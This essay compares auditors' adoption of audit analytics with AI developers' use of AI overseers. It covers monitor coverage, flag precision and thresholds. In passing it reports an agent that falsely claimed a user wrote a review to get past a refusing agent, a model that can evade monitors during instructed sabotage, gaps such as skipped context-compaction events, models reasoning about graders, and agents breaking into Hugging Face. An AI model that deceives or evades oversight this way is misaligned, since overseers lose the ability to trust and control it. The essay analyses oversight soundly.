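# What auditors' use of automated analytics predicts about AI systems overseeing other AI systems

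## Audits, audit analytics and AI overseers

Audit analytics is software that examines accounting data to find patterns or unusual items for an audit. Auditors have used it for more than a decade, and it ranges from simple rules to machine learning. Companies that build AI now similarly use AI systems to read the work of other AI systems and pick out what a person should look at. An AI system in that role is an AI overseer, and the system it checks is the overseen model. In both fields, a machine produces part of the assurance evidence, which is the information someone relies on when declaring that a set of accounts, or a model, meets a standard. Auditors have been in this position for longer, so we can use their experience to make predictions about AI oversight, then check those predictions against evidence from AI oversight itself.

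### What an audit promises

A company's managers prepare its financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the firms that perform those audits. *AS 1000* (2024), the PCAOB's general standard, makes managers responsible for the statements and the auditor responsible for the opinion. It also requires the auditor to be independent of the company, both in fact and in appearance.

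The opinion offers reasonable assurance, which Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes in *Description of the auditor’s responsibilities for the audit of the financial statements* (2026) as a high level of assurance but no guarantee that an audit will always detect a material misstatement. A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or with others, to influence the economic decisions that people base on the accounts. A month of invented sales at a supermarket chain would be material, unlike a misfiled taxi fare. Neither regulator's text attaches a percentage to reasonable assurance. According to the PCAOB, the auditor reaches it by reducing audit risk, the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts, to an "appropriately low level". The FRC warns that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error,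 because people who commit fraud may collude, forge documents, leave things out on purpose or override the company's controls.

An auditor who is satisfied with the accounts gives an unmodified opinion. If the accounts contain material misstatements, the auditor gives a qualified opinion when their effects are limited and an adverse opinion when they are pervasive. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may also give a qualified opinion or, if the possible effects are pervasive, issue a disclaimer, which means declining to give an opinion. Auditors can therefore formally report a lack of evidence without finding that the accounts are right or wrong.

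An engagement team does most of the work. Its members must exercise professional skepticism, which means keeping a questioning mind and assessing the evidence critically. A skeptical auditor assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and accepts only persuasive evidence. The engagement partner, the senior auditor who signs off the work, must determine that sufficient evidence supports the judgments behind the audit report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, a standard on planning, the partner can have team members help with supervision, but this does not reduce the partner's responsibility.

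An inspector from the regulator may later review the auditor's work. In Britain, the FRC's Audit Quality Review team does this. The written file matters a great deal in these reviews, and AS 1000 requires auditors to document their evidence partly so that reviewers can judge the quality of their work.

### Risk, evidence and the size of a test

Auditors work out where the accounts are likely to be wrong and gather evidence about whether they are. Software can help with both tasks, and the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explain that a procedure is classified by its purpose. An auditor who runs a year's sales through a tool and notices that sales to one customer, or in one location, look riskier than the rest is doing risk assessment. Using the tool to check the dates, amounts or terms of the recorded sales is a substantive procedure,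 a direct test of the figures, if the auditor counts the results towards the opinion. Auditors also test controls, which are the company's own safeguards, such as a rule that two people approve each payment. One procedure may serve several purposes, but the 2024 amendments require it to achieve each of them.

If an audit tool misjudges a risk, later tests may still catch the problem. A mistake can do more harm when the tool's output is itself the test, because fewer steps remain before the auditor signs the opinion.

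Auditors also choose how much to test. They can select specific items, draw a sample that they expect to represent the whole, or test every transaction, which is called full-population testing. Suppose a ledger holds 100,000 sales and ten of them are fictitious. A simple random sample of 60 has about a 0.6 per cent chance of including at least one of the ten, whereas a full-population test covers them all. But the tool marks a fictitious sale only if the sale differs from a genuine one in some respect that the test examines.

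The PCAOB's examples of such tests include searches for sales above a certain amount, sales that particular employees processed, and sales whose shipping and invoice dates do not match. A search may return dozens or even hundreds of flags, which are items that the tool marks as needing attention.

### Matching revenue to cash

Bookkeepers record every transaction as a debit in one account and a credit in another. A sale normally appears as a credit to revenue, matched by a debit to cash if the customer paid at once or to receivables ("debtors" in British usage) if the customer still owes the money. An auditor can therefore use a tool to check every credit to revenue for a matching debit to cash or receivables. The FRC's September 2023 guidance, *Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics*, uses this test as its worked example.

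Suppose 96,000 of a shop's 100,000 revenue entries fit the pattern the auditor told the tool to expect. The FRC calls the other 4,000 entries "outliers". The auditor reviews them and finds that 3,900 are purchases made with gift cards. The shop received the money when it sold the card, so spending the card produces a debit to a gift-card account instead of to cash. These 3,900 entries are false positives, which are flagged items that turn out to be in order. The auditor adds gift cards to the expected patterns and runs the tool again. If nobody has tested the gift-card balance yet, the auditor may also have to gather evidence on it.

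That leaves 100 entries. Once the auditor has analysed them and ruled out bad settings and bad data, they become exceptions, and the auditor begins substantive testing. Precision, the share of flagged items that are real problems, depends heavily on the expectations the auditor sets in the tool.

The 96,000 entries that matched also need care, because a match shows only that the ledger is internally consistent. An employee who invents a sale can record it as money owed by a customer, and the entry will fit the pattern. The FRC's example avoids this problem by assuming that auditors have already tested cash and receivables, so the matching extends assurance from those balances to revenue. Where auditors have no such testing to rely on, the FRC expects them to design further procedures for the items the tool did not flag.

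The FRC's guidance uses "audit data analytics" only for tools without AI or machine learning. The PCAOB prefers "technology-assisted analysis", and it did not aim its 2024 amendments at AI either. Here, "audit analytics" covers tools with and without AI or machine learning, because people using either kind must decide which flags to pursue and how far to trust the output. Which kind a study examined still matters, because an auditor can state the revenue rule above in a sentence, but nobody can do that for a large machine-learning model.

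### AI overseers and their three jobs

Scalable oversight means methods for keeping supervision reliable when AI systems produce more work, or harder work, than people can check unaided. Two widely used definitions differ in emphasis. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, trace one to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

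Bodkin and colleagues think volume is the more immediate danger, since AI can produce more than humans can review long before its work exceeds what experts can understand. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75 per cent or more of their new code, and they quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The comparison with auditing is strongest for volume, because an auditor can usually understand any single invoice but cannot read a million of them. The comparison is less useful for work that the reviewer could not judge even with unlimited time.

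The shortage of human attention is most obvious with AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define an agent partly as a system that people oversee far less often than it acts. Asking people to approve more of the steps has drawbacks, which Syed and colleagues say include approval fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mandatory human oversight can also give false assurance when the reviewers are unable to do the checking, according to *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in businesses.

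This has led to interest in having machines share the work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the aim as enabling weaker but trustworthy overseers, whether people, smaller models or groups of imperfect evaluators, to supervise stronger systems. Researchers have proposed debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, and iterated amplification, which breaks a hard evaluation into smaller ones that people can manage. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. The overseers in daily use, many of which are models that read a transcript and return a verdict, are simpler and do three jobs.

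**Watching a deployed agent.** In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed the agents' tool use and internal reasoning after sessions ended, and sent suspicious cases to people. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the company was also monitoring all outside use of that model in which it operates tools.

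Other overseers intervene before an agent acts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions by coding agents. In one internal case, a user had told Fable 5.1 to post a code review, but a second agent refused to post it without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new agent with a message in the user's name, falsely claiming that the user had written the review. The classifier blocked the command. An accountant would probably call this an internal control rather than an audit, because it prevents an action instead of examining it afterwards.

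In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or another language model. In Constitutional AI, for example, an AI system judges answers against written principles, which partly replaces human judgment. Because the scores shape the model's behaviour, the model can learn to repeat mistakes that the grader misses. Anthropic also had a separate AI rater read Mythos 5.1's training transcripts for signs that the model was reasoning about its grader. The rater found such signs in most of the long agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning.

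**Producing evidence for a release decision.** Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put it through an automated behavioural audit, a set of interactive tests for misconduct such as misleading users or ignoring explicit limits. On overall misaligned behaviour, the model scored slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5 and better than Claude Mythos 5. Experts read hundreds of transcripts, and AI systems helped to review many more. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a near-final draft of the alignment assessment with internal discussions, and published the model's opinion that the draft was accurate but had some omissions. OpenAI's launch evidence for GPT-6 Astra included a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A person might confirm only some of those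 flags as misbehaviour, just as an auditor might find only 100 exceptions among 4,000 outliers.

### How the two fields correspond

| In an audit | In AI oversight | Common role |
|---|---|---|
| Company ledger | Agent logs | The record under examination |
| Audit analytic | AI overseer | Picks out items for attention |
| Engagement team | Human reviewers | Investigate and judge those items |
| Audit opinion | Safety claim | A conclusion on which others rely |
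| Regulator's inspector | Outside evaluator | An external check on that conclusion |

Some of these pairs fit better than others. An auditor must be independent, but the people who review agent logs often work for the company that built the agent. An outside evaluator often tests the model directly, which makes the evaluator something like a second auditor rather than an inspector who reviews the auditor's work. Safety claims also have no agreed level of assurance comparable to reasonable assurance in auditing. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Brundage and colleagues for four AI assurance levels, from limited to very high. Third-party auditors would get months of deep access from the second level up.

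How well audits predict AI oversight depends on whether the same causes operate in both. Suppose auditors leave flags uninvestigated because they have too little time to check them all. Reviewers of agent logs can face the same shortage, so we would expect them to leave flags uninvestigated too. We would have no reason to expect this if the auditors were following a rule specific to accounting standards. Even a shared cause may produce a different result if an AI overseer can investigate its own flags or an overseen model can learn to avoid them. Bodkin and colleagues give the more general caution that established schemes for certifying people, such as those for nuclear operators or financial statements, deal with systems whose principles are well understood, which is not yet true of advanced AI. Each prediction therefore needs its own test against evidence from AI oversight, since auditing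 could be a good guide to how often people follow up flags but a poor one to how much they trust the tool.

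## Where auditors use analytics, and where they still do not

Large accounting firms have made big promises about audit analytics. In 2016 Cathy Engelbert, then chief executive of Deloitte, expected accounting and auditing to change more in the next five or six years than they had in the last 30. In 2019 EY reported that it was investing $1 billion in new technologies. *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics* (Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues, 2020) compares statements like these with a count of what auditors did with the tools on real audits. The count covers audits of 2017 accounts and is now dated, but it is still useful because most research from that period relied on interviews, where people can praise a technology they hardly use.

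### What auditors did on 109 audits

Eilifsen and colleagues first interviewed the heads of professional practice, who are responsible for audit methods, at the five largest international accounting firms in Norway. They then gave a questionnaire to 216 people, mostly partners and managers, who had worked on 109 audits. Those who answered the questions about use had access to the audit files, so they did not have to rely on memory. The researchers listed 38 steps of an audit, from deciding whether to accept the client to the final review, and asked in which steps the team had used analytics.

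The teams averaged seven steps per audit, and 28 of the 109 used no analytics. These numbers probably overstate ordinary practice, because the firms picked about a quarter of the audits expecting heavy use in them. Those audits averaged 9.6 steps, while the rest, which the firms drew at random from their client lists, averaged about six.

Few of these auditors objected to the tools. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, they gave an average of 5.44 to the statement that their firm's analytics improve audit quality and 2.93 to the statement that they were personally hesitant to use them. They were somewhat less positive about the effect on quality in the particular audit they had worked on, giving it an average of 4.85.

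The table gives the number of audits on which teams used analytics for some of the 38 steps.

| Phase of the audit | Step | Audits, out of 109 |
|---|---|---|
| Client acceptance | Deciding whether to take on or keep the client | 25 |
| Fraud risk | Assessing the risk of fraud | 19 |
| Planning | Reviewing the client's operations and performance | 33 |
| Planning | Identifying and assessing key risks | 27 |
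| Internal controls | Testing controls with data from the client | 37 |
| Substantive testing | Testing journal entries | 74 |
| Substantive testing | Calculating the size of a sample | 55 |
| Substantive testing | Drawing a random sample | 51 |
| Substantive testing | Matching amounts across two or three records | 36 |
| Substantive testing | Statistical calculations for prediction | 21 |
| Substantive testing | Clustering, decision trees and similar grouping | 10 |
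| Substantive testing | Statistical regression | 9 |
| Substantive testing | Text mining of contracts or reports | 3 |
| Final review | Reconciling the final accounts with the ledger | 26 |
| Final review | Forming the audit opinion | 9 |

Testing journal entries was the only step for which auditors used analytics on more than about half of the audits. A journal entry is a single posting to the ledger, and auditors look for unusual ones because a dishonest manager can use them to alter the accounts. The low use of analytics for fraud risk surprised Eilifsen and colleagues, because promoters of analytics had said the tools would be especially valuable there.

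The advanced methods in the substantive group were rare, and most of the work needed no special software. The teams named a tool 1,232 times. Excel accounted for 743 of these mentions, more than half of which involved only its basic functions. Statistical packages and programming languages together made up about 5 per cent of the 1,232.

Surveys elsewhere had similar results. Eilifsen and colleagues cite a 2017 FRC review of analytics in 19 audits by the six largest British firms. The FRC found mostly basic tools and little or no use of advanced ones, even though the firms had nominated three of the audits to show off a particular tool. In a 2017 Canadian survey of 394 auditors, 20 per cent had used advanced analytics.

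### Sampling, risk assessment and evidence

Auditors in Norway used analytics most often on journal entries, and next most often to calculate sample sizes and draw samples. On about half of these audits, they used software to help them sample, although promoters of analytics often present full-population testing as the replacement for sampling.

The data auditors collected helps explain why sampling survived. Of the 81 teams that used analytics, 80 took data from the general ledger, the company's central record of transactions. Only 26 took data from records of what the company owed suppliers, 25 from records of what customers owed, and 12 from inventory records. Testing every line of a ledger can reveal an unusual entry, but it cannot establish that the goods were shipped. For that, an auditor needs a delivery note or some other document from outside the ledger. If software cannot read those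 documents, someone has to open them one at a time, and sampling keeps that work manageable.

In the United States, the PCAOB started a research project on data and technology in 2017 and described the results when it amended its standards in 2024. By then more firms, including smaller ones, were using analytics in their audits, although use varied between firms and between audits at the same firm. The PCAOB found that auditors mainly used analytics to identify and assess risks, but some were increasingly using them to gather evidence, for example by testing the details of every item in a population. Its staff saw the tools used mostly to test revenue and the related receivables, inventory, journal entries, investments and expected credit losses, which are estimates of how much borrowers or customers will fail to pay.

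The pattern looks different in Norway, where about 60 per cent of recorded uses were in substantive testing and only 18 per cent in planning. Part of the difference is probably due to counting methods. The Norwegian questionnaire listed 19 steps under substantive testing and seven under planning, and its totals include sample-size calculations and many uses of Excel. The PCAOB's staff considered only tools that the firms classed as data analytics, and counted a spreadsheet only if someone had built it to work like such a tool. The PCAOB also gave no percentages, so readers cannot calculate from its account how far American practice had moved beyond the Norwegian audits of six years earlier.

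The weight auditors gave the output matters more here than the number of audit steps that used analytics. Auditors in Norway mostly used the output as supplementary evidence, and only nine teams used analytics when forming the opinion. The large Canadian firms used analytics mainly to corroborate evidence from other sources. The American auditors who tested whole populations relied on analytics more heavily, since a test of every item can replace a sample. The PCAOB wrote of "some auditors" doing this, which suggests it was not yet standard practice in 2024.

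### Why use stayed limited

Auditors used analytics much more when the client's computer systems were highly integrated. Eilifsen and colleagues counted an average of 11 uses of analytics with these clients and six with the others. Some companies run accounting, payroll, stock and production on a single system, from which an auditor can extract data in a consistent form. When asked whether it was easy to collect enough data from clients, auditors gave an average answer close to neutral.

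Cost is harder to assess. Extracting the data does not seem to have been the main expense. Only about 16 per cent of the audits that collected client data spent more than 20 hours on it, while the average audit took 891 hours. Changing an established way of working may have been a larger expense. Teams used analytics an average of six times per audit on 95 continuing audits, compared with 14 times per audit on 14 audits of new clients. A new client has no old audit plan to rewrite, and firms had often promised analytics while competing for the work. One participant said that if you have written about data analytics all over the tender, you have to use it once you win. But the comparison includes only 14 audits of new clients, and firms had chosen at least four of those because they expected heavy use. The head of one firm said that piloting new tools on live audits was too expensive and preferred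 to let the firm's offices in other countries go first.

Lack of training seems a weaker explanation, judging by the auditors' self-assessments. They rated their ability to interpret analytics results at 4.80 out of 7 and, on average, mildly disagreed that their teams lacked the technical competence to use the tools. They rated their programming and data-handling skills lower, at 3.43. But people can misjudge their own competence, and the differences between firms suggest that training and support may have mattered more than the auditors thought. The firm that trained its audit teams extensively averaged 11.7 uses per audit, a firm that gave the work to a central team of specialists averaged 7.7, and the firm that was waiting for others averaged 4.6. With five firms, the pattern is only suggestive.

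Auditors also worried about how inspectors would judge evidence from analytics, and all five heads of professional practice said they were significantly uncertain about this. Norway's financial regulator had told several firms that it would form its opinion after inspecting finished audits, so auditors could find out whether a method was acceptable only after relying on it. All the firms told their teams not to use analytics as the only form of evidence on audits that the PCAOB might inspect. One partner said that everyone knew they should be using analytics, but they were not quite sure how, the cost was high and nobody knew what the inspectors would say, so "you wait a bit."

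This worry about inspection probably affected what auditors did with the output more than how often they ran the tools. Inspectors pay more attention to audits of listed companies, so if the worry had stopped auditors from running analytics, use should have been clearly lower on those audits. It was almost the same, at 6.3 steps against 6.4 for large unlisted companies. Adding an analytic to the file carries little risk, but an auditor who leaves out the usual sample because of it has to defend that decision to an inspector who may disagree.

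The American rules gave cautious auditors another reason to keep sampling. The PCAOB's standards covered how to plan, perform and evaluate a sample, but did not specify what an auditor should do about items identified by a test of a whole population. The 2024 amendments address this, but only for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies, they first apply to the 2026 accounts, nine years after the PCAOB began its research.

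Eilifsen and colleagues expected use to remain limited until firms built analytics into their methods and rewards, regulators explicitly accepted the results, and auditors found that the tools saved effort and produced good evidence on their own audits. They also noticed that firms were advertising analytics to clients much more actively than they were seeking approval from inspectors. A firm can impress a client by adding a tool to its existing work, but before it drops an old test, it needs to be confident that the inspector will accept the new one.

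### The prediction for AI overseers

Auditors' use of analytics therefore predicts that developers will first use AI overseers to supplement their existing evidence, and only later, if ever, to replace it. It also predicts uneven coverage, with the largest gaps where agents run on unusual systems that the overseer cannot easily read.

AI developers should adopt automated oversight faster than auditors have adopted analytics, because two of the obstacles are smaller. An auditor needs data from a client, whereas a developer usually holds the logs of the agents it runs. No regulator inspects AI oversight files the way the PCAOB inspects audits, so a developer has less reason to fear that an inspector will reject its method. The cost of running the tools is still an obstacle, because an overseer that reads everything another model does needs a lot of computing power.

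The prediction has two parts, coverage and replacement, which need separate evidence. Coverage is how much of the record an overseer reads. Replacement means that people have stopped gathering some other kind of evidence because the overseer exists. In the Norwegian journal-entry tests, for example, a tool may have processed every entry in the ledger while the auditor still treated its output as a supplement.

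### How much AI overseers read

Most of the public detail about monitoring inside AI companies comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's coverage figures are the most specific. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) from its internal coding agents over five months. According to IT Brief UK, less than 0.1 per cent of traffic remained unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups.

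Outside researchers later produced lower figures. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise by one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety non-profits. They examined the system as it stood on 21 July 2026. They could read OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much agent activity OpenAI monitored.

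*Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 99.2 per cent of traffic from internal agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring. Across all agentic traffic from OpenAI's strongest models, the share was somewhere between 75 and 94 per cent. The monitor did not cover reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began.

The 99.2 per cent and OpenAI's earlier figure may differ because they cover different months or count traffic differently. The wide range for the strongest models is more informative, because even two researchers with access to the company's code could only place the unmonitored share between 6 and 25 per cent. An auditor who loads a ledger into a tool can check coverage more easily, since the total of the loaded entries should agree with the balances in the accounts. A company with many teams running agents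 in different ways may have no comparable total.

Some traffic that was eligible for monitoring also went unread. When an agent's working memory fills up, the agent condenses it, and the monitor skipped these events. Constantin reports METR's estimate that this left about 10 per cent of eligible Codex traffic unread from May to July. Combined with the 99.2 per cent, this means the monitor read roughly 89 per cent of Codex traffic in those months. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the outsiders arrived and fixed it while the outsiders were there.

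Coverage then grew quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on 3 September, states that the company monitors all internal tool-using activity by Astra models for misalignment. OpenAI also extended this monitoring to customers' use of Astra, at what it called "significant compute cost". OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that by the end of October the company was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra.

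OpenAI expanded its monitoring much faster than the audit record would suggest. By its own account, the monitoring left out reinforcement learning runs in July but covered all of them for its most capable models by October. Part of the reason is that OpenAI could order its teams to comply. It made monitoring one of several compulsory safeguards for Astra, and it paused internal work that did not comply until the teams responsible had fixed it. By contrast, none of the five Norwegian firms had made advanced analytics mandatory, and the partner and manager on each audit largely decided whether to use them.

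OpenAI was also under much more pressure than the Norwegian auditors, who were responding to sales promises and encouragement from head office. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. The company then introduced strict controls on training and testing, and tightened them further once it judged that Astra might reach its highest category of hacking ability. Predictions based on auditors' ordinary habits will therefore probably underestimate how quickly AI coverage grows, at least at a developer that has just had a serious incident.

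The prediction about where gaps appear was more accurate. OpenAI's remaining gap in March was mainly in custom and local setups, much as Norwegian auditors used analytics less when a client's systems were poorly integrated. In both fields, someone has to connect the tool to the record, and that takes more work when a system is unusual.

### What people still read

OpenAI describes its internal monitoring as a series of layers. Activation probes, small classifiers that examine a model's internal calculations, run first. A reviewer model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation follow, and people respond at the end. People worked much more directly with the tools on the Norwegian audits. Members of the regular audit team did most of the analytic work on 56 of the 81 audits that used analytics, and specialists did it on nearly all the others.

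According to the March figures, OpenAI's monitor sent people about 1,000 alerts over five months, from "tens of millions" of trajectories. Even if that means only ten million, the monitor sent about one alert for every 10,000 trajectories. Staff may have read other trajectories for other reasons, but they could have read only a tiny share of the total.

No team of people had ever read tens of millions of trajectories, so the monitor did not replace human reading on that scale. Auditors usually add an analytic to a file that already contains samples, bank confirmations and interviews with managers. For most internal agent sessions, the monitor may be the only review there has ever been. Even if OpenAI removed nothing when it added the monitor, it may depend on it more heavily than an auditor depends on an analytic, because there is often no older evidence about the same session.

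When OpenAI makes claims about a model as a whole, its practice looks more like an audit. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 3 December 2026) describes three sources of evidence: monitoring during training and deployment, fixed evaluations, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each falls short. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted deployment before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI calls monitoring an additional layer of protection and treats the model's own alignment as the primary one. Similarly, Anthropic still had experts read transcripts before it released Mythos 5.1.

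The evidence behind release decisions so far fits the prediction that new tools are first added to older evidence. Norwegian firms kept their older tests partly because they did not know what inspectors would accept. OpenAI has a more direct reason to keep other evidence, because its own tests found that Astra can sometimes evade the internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. In auditing, a person may falsify a ledger to get past the software, but the ledger itself cannot act to evade it. If uncertainty about inspectors were the only thing holding auditors back, clear rules could remove it. Such rules would not stop a model from evading its monitors, so developers may have reason to keep their other evidence for longer than auditors do.

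It is too early to test the second half of the prediction, that replacement comes late. OpenAI's internal monitoring had been running for only about five months in March 2026, whereas the PCAOB was still describing a gradual shift in auditing after a decade of growing use. One sign that people may give up older checks sooner in AI development is that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam barely looks at raw code, though reading it was once an ordinary way to catch mistakes. One person's habits do not show how OpenAI's staff work in general. But a programmer who stops reading code may have no equivalent of the inspectors who might ask to see an auditor's sample. Better evidence would be a record of how much code and how many transcripts people read each month as monitoring expands, similar to the Norwegian count of what auditors did at each step.

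## How items get flagged and how thresholds are set

How much people have to read depends on how many items the tool flags. Whoever sets up the tool largely controls that number, often before seeing any flags.

### From a ledger to a list

A tool scores each entry by how much it differs from a normal one. An auditor can specify what is normal, for instance that staff post entries on weekdays, or a machine-learning model can learn it from the ledger. The tool flags entries that score above a threshold.

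A simple rule flags every entry that matches it, and the threshold is part of the rule. Gronewald, Rombach and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in General Ledger Data*, tested four such rules on journal entries. The rules flagged the 1,000 largest entries, cash payments above €1,500, entries recorded ten or more days after the document date, and entries made at weekends or outside working hours. An auditor could shorten the list by changing a threshold to 500 entries, €5,000 or 20 days.

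The researchers ran the rules on a synthetic ledger of 51,076 entries in which they had planted 573 anomalies. The rules flagged all 573, but this was to be expected because the researchers had planted anomalies only among entries that the rules would flag. The rules also flagged 10,019 ordinary entries, so about 95 per cent of the flagged entries were false positives.

A learned score can combine several weak signs, such as an unusual user and an unusual account. In the same experiment, the researchers tested an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the ledger at random until each entry stands alone. Unusual entries separate after fewer splits, so they get higher scores. On its own, the isolation forest found 554 of the 573 anomalies. When the researchers also gave it the results of the four rules, it found all 573 with 1,881 false positives, less than a fifth as many as the rules had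 produced. Keeping only the entries that both the rules and the original forest had flagged cut the false positives to 1,214 but missed 19 anomalies.

The researchers also tried an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each entry into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Entries that it rebuilds less accurately get higher scores. These scores have no natural cut-off, so the researchers flagged the 1 per cent of entries with the highest scores. This fixed the list at about 511 of the 51,076 entries regardless of how many were wrong, so the tool could not have flagged all 573 anomalies even with a perfect ranking.

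### How many flags are real problems

Precision depends on the share of entries that are bad (p), the share of bad entries that the tool flags (the detection rate, s), and the share of good entries that the tool flags (the false positive rate, a).

A ledger with N entries contains p·N bad ones, and the tool flags p·s·N of them. It also contains (1 − p)·N good entries, of which the tool flags (1 − p)·a·N. Dividing the bad flags by all the flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

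precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·a)

Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are bad. A tool that detects 90 per cent of bad entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones will flag 90 bad entries and 9,999 good ones, so its precision, the share of flagged entries that are bad, is about 0.9 per cent.

Even if the tool caught all 100 bad entries, precision would still be only about 1 per cent, because bad entries are so rare that almost everything on the list is a good entry flagged by mistake. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent instead would raise precision to about 8 per cent.

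If an auditor needed ten minutes for each of the 10,089 flags, checking them all would take about 1,680 hours, nearly twice the 891 hours the average audit took in the Norwegian study. A team that checked only 200 flags, picked at random, would find about two bad entries on average and would have roughly a one-in-six chance of finding none.

Ranking the flags by score can help the team find many more bad entries in the same 200 reviews. If bad entries tend to score higher and 40 of them are in the top 200, the team would find 40 instead of two. Reading only the top 200 is equivalent to raising the threshold. The detection rate falls from 90 to 40 per cent, but the false positive rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.016 per cent, and precision rises to 20 per cent. The shorter list leaves out 50 bad entries that were on the longer one, but the team would have had time to read very few of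 those.

### Detectors on four real ledgers

The benefit of ranking depends on how good the scores are. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, tested nine detectors on one-year ledgers from four real companies. They altered 1.5 per cent of the entries to create five types of anomaly: extreme amounts, extreme payment periods, previously unused accounts, new contra accounts (the account on the other side of an entry), and unusual pairs of familiar accounts. The detectors ranked all the entries without labels identifying the altered ones.

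The table shows what an auditor would have found by reading the first 100 entries on the list from the detector with the most hits. The hits are averages over five runs, and the two rates are calculated from those averages.

| Ledger | Entries | Altered entries | Found in first 100 | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3,461 | 52 | 40 | 77% | 1.8% |
| A | 5,080 | 76 | 29 | 38% | 1.4% |
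| B | 17,505 | 263 | 42 | 16% | 0.3% |
| D | 279,975 | 4,200 | 98 | 2% | 0.0007% |

On the three smaller ledgers, the most productive detector was a nearest-neighbour method, which gives an entry a high score if it differs a lot from even the entries most similar to it. On ledger A, it flagged 100 entries, including 29 of the 76 that had been altered. A random sample of 100 would have included one or two altered entries.

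These results may understate the detectors' precision. The researchers counted every unaltered entry as clean, but nobody had checked the original ledgers for errors, so some of the 71 could be real problems. However, altered entries were 150 times as common here as bad entries in the million-entry example, which raises precision. If only one entry in 10,000 were bad, a tool with ledger A's detection and false positive rates would have a precision of about 0.3 per cent.

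In ledger D, three detectors each found 98 altered entries in the first 100, but about 96 of these were of a single type, entries posted to an account that nobody had used before. The three methods look for entries that do not fit patterns in the rest of the data. Each account had its own column, so a new account produced a column that no pattern could explain. The nearest-neighbour method found only 34 altered entries, but they were spread over more types. An auditor relying on one of the lists with 98 hits would have learned almost nothing about the other four risks.

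How the researchers represented the data mattered as much as the detection method. They gave separate columns only to the 20 most common contra accounts and recorded the rest by how often they appeared. None of the nine detectors found more than 15 per cent of the new contra accounts on any ledger.

An entry can also be rare without being wrong. Gronewald and colleagues ran the same detectors on a public synthetic ledger of 102,429 entries, including 850 anomalies of eight types. For five detectors, at least 96 of the 100 highest-ranked entries were legitimate entries on rarely used accounts, such as rent and wages. The nearest-neighbour method found the most anomalies in its first 1,000 entries, but did not reach its first "cross-linked clearing", a payment matched to an unrelated transaction, until entry 4,641. Two detectors that found fewer anomalies in their first 1,000 entries found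 all eight types within their first 1,400. The best detector can therefore depend on how far down the list the auditor has time to read.

### Changing the settings after the first run

An auditor who gets too many flags can change the settings and rerun the tool. The FRC's guidance on exceptions explains when this is acceptable. The guidance is not binding and deals mainly with tests that count as direct evidence about the figures. Its cover is dated August 2021, but the regulator's website gives the publication date as September 2023.

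According to the FRC, a very long list is often a sign of badly chosen settings, especially when an auditor first uses a tool on a dataset. The auditor may then correct the settings, as with the gift-card sales, where the change reflects a better understanding of the shop. Only the outliers that remain after such corrections count as exceptions.

The FRC found that good auditors analyse outliers using what they know about the company, discuss them with management, and return to the underlying data if they didn't fully understand it at first. Management can often explain a strange pattern quickly, but managers are also responsible for the accounts being audited.

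The guidance rejects three other reasons for changing the settings:

- **Cutting the workload.** An auditor without enough time to deal with the outliers should revise the audit plan to get more time or staff.
- **Matching last year's count.** The company may have changed, so the auditor should base expectations mainly on the current year.
- **Hiding poor data.** The auditor should deal with the data before running the tool. If a change of computer system spoiled some months' records, the auditor can run the tool on the other months and test the spoiled ones in another way.

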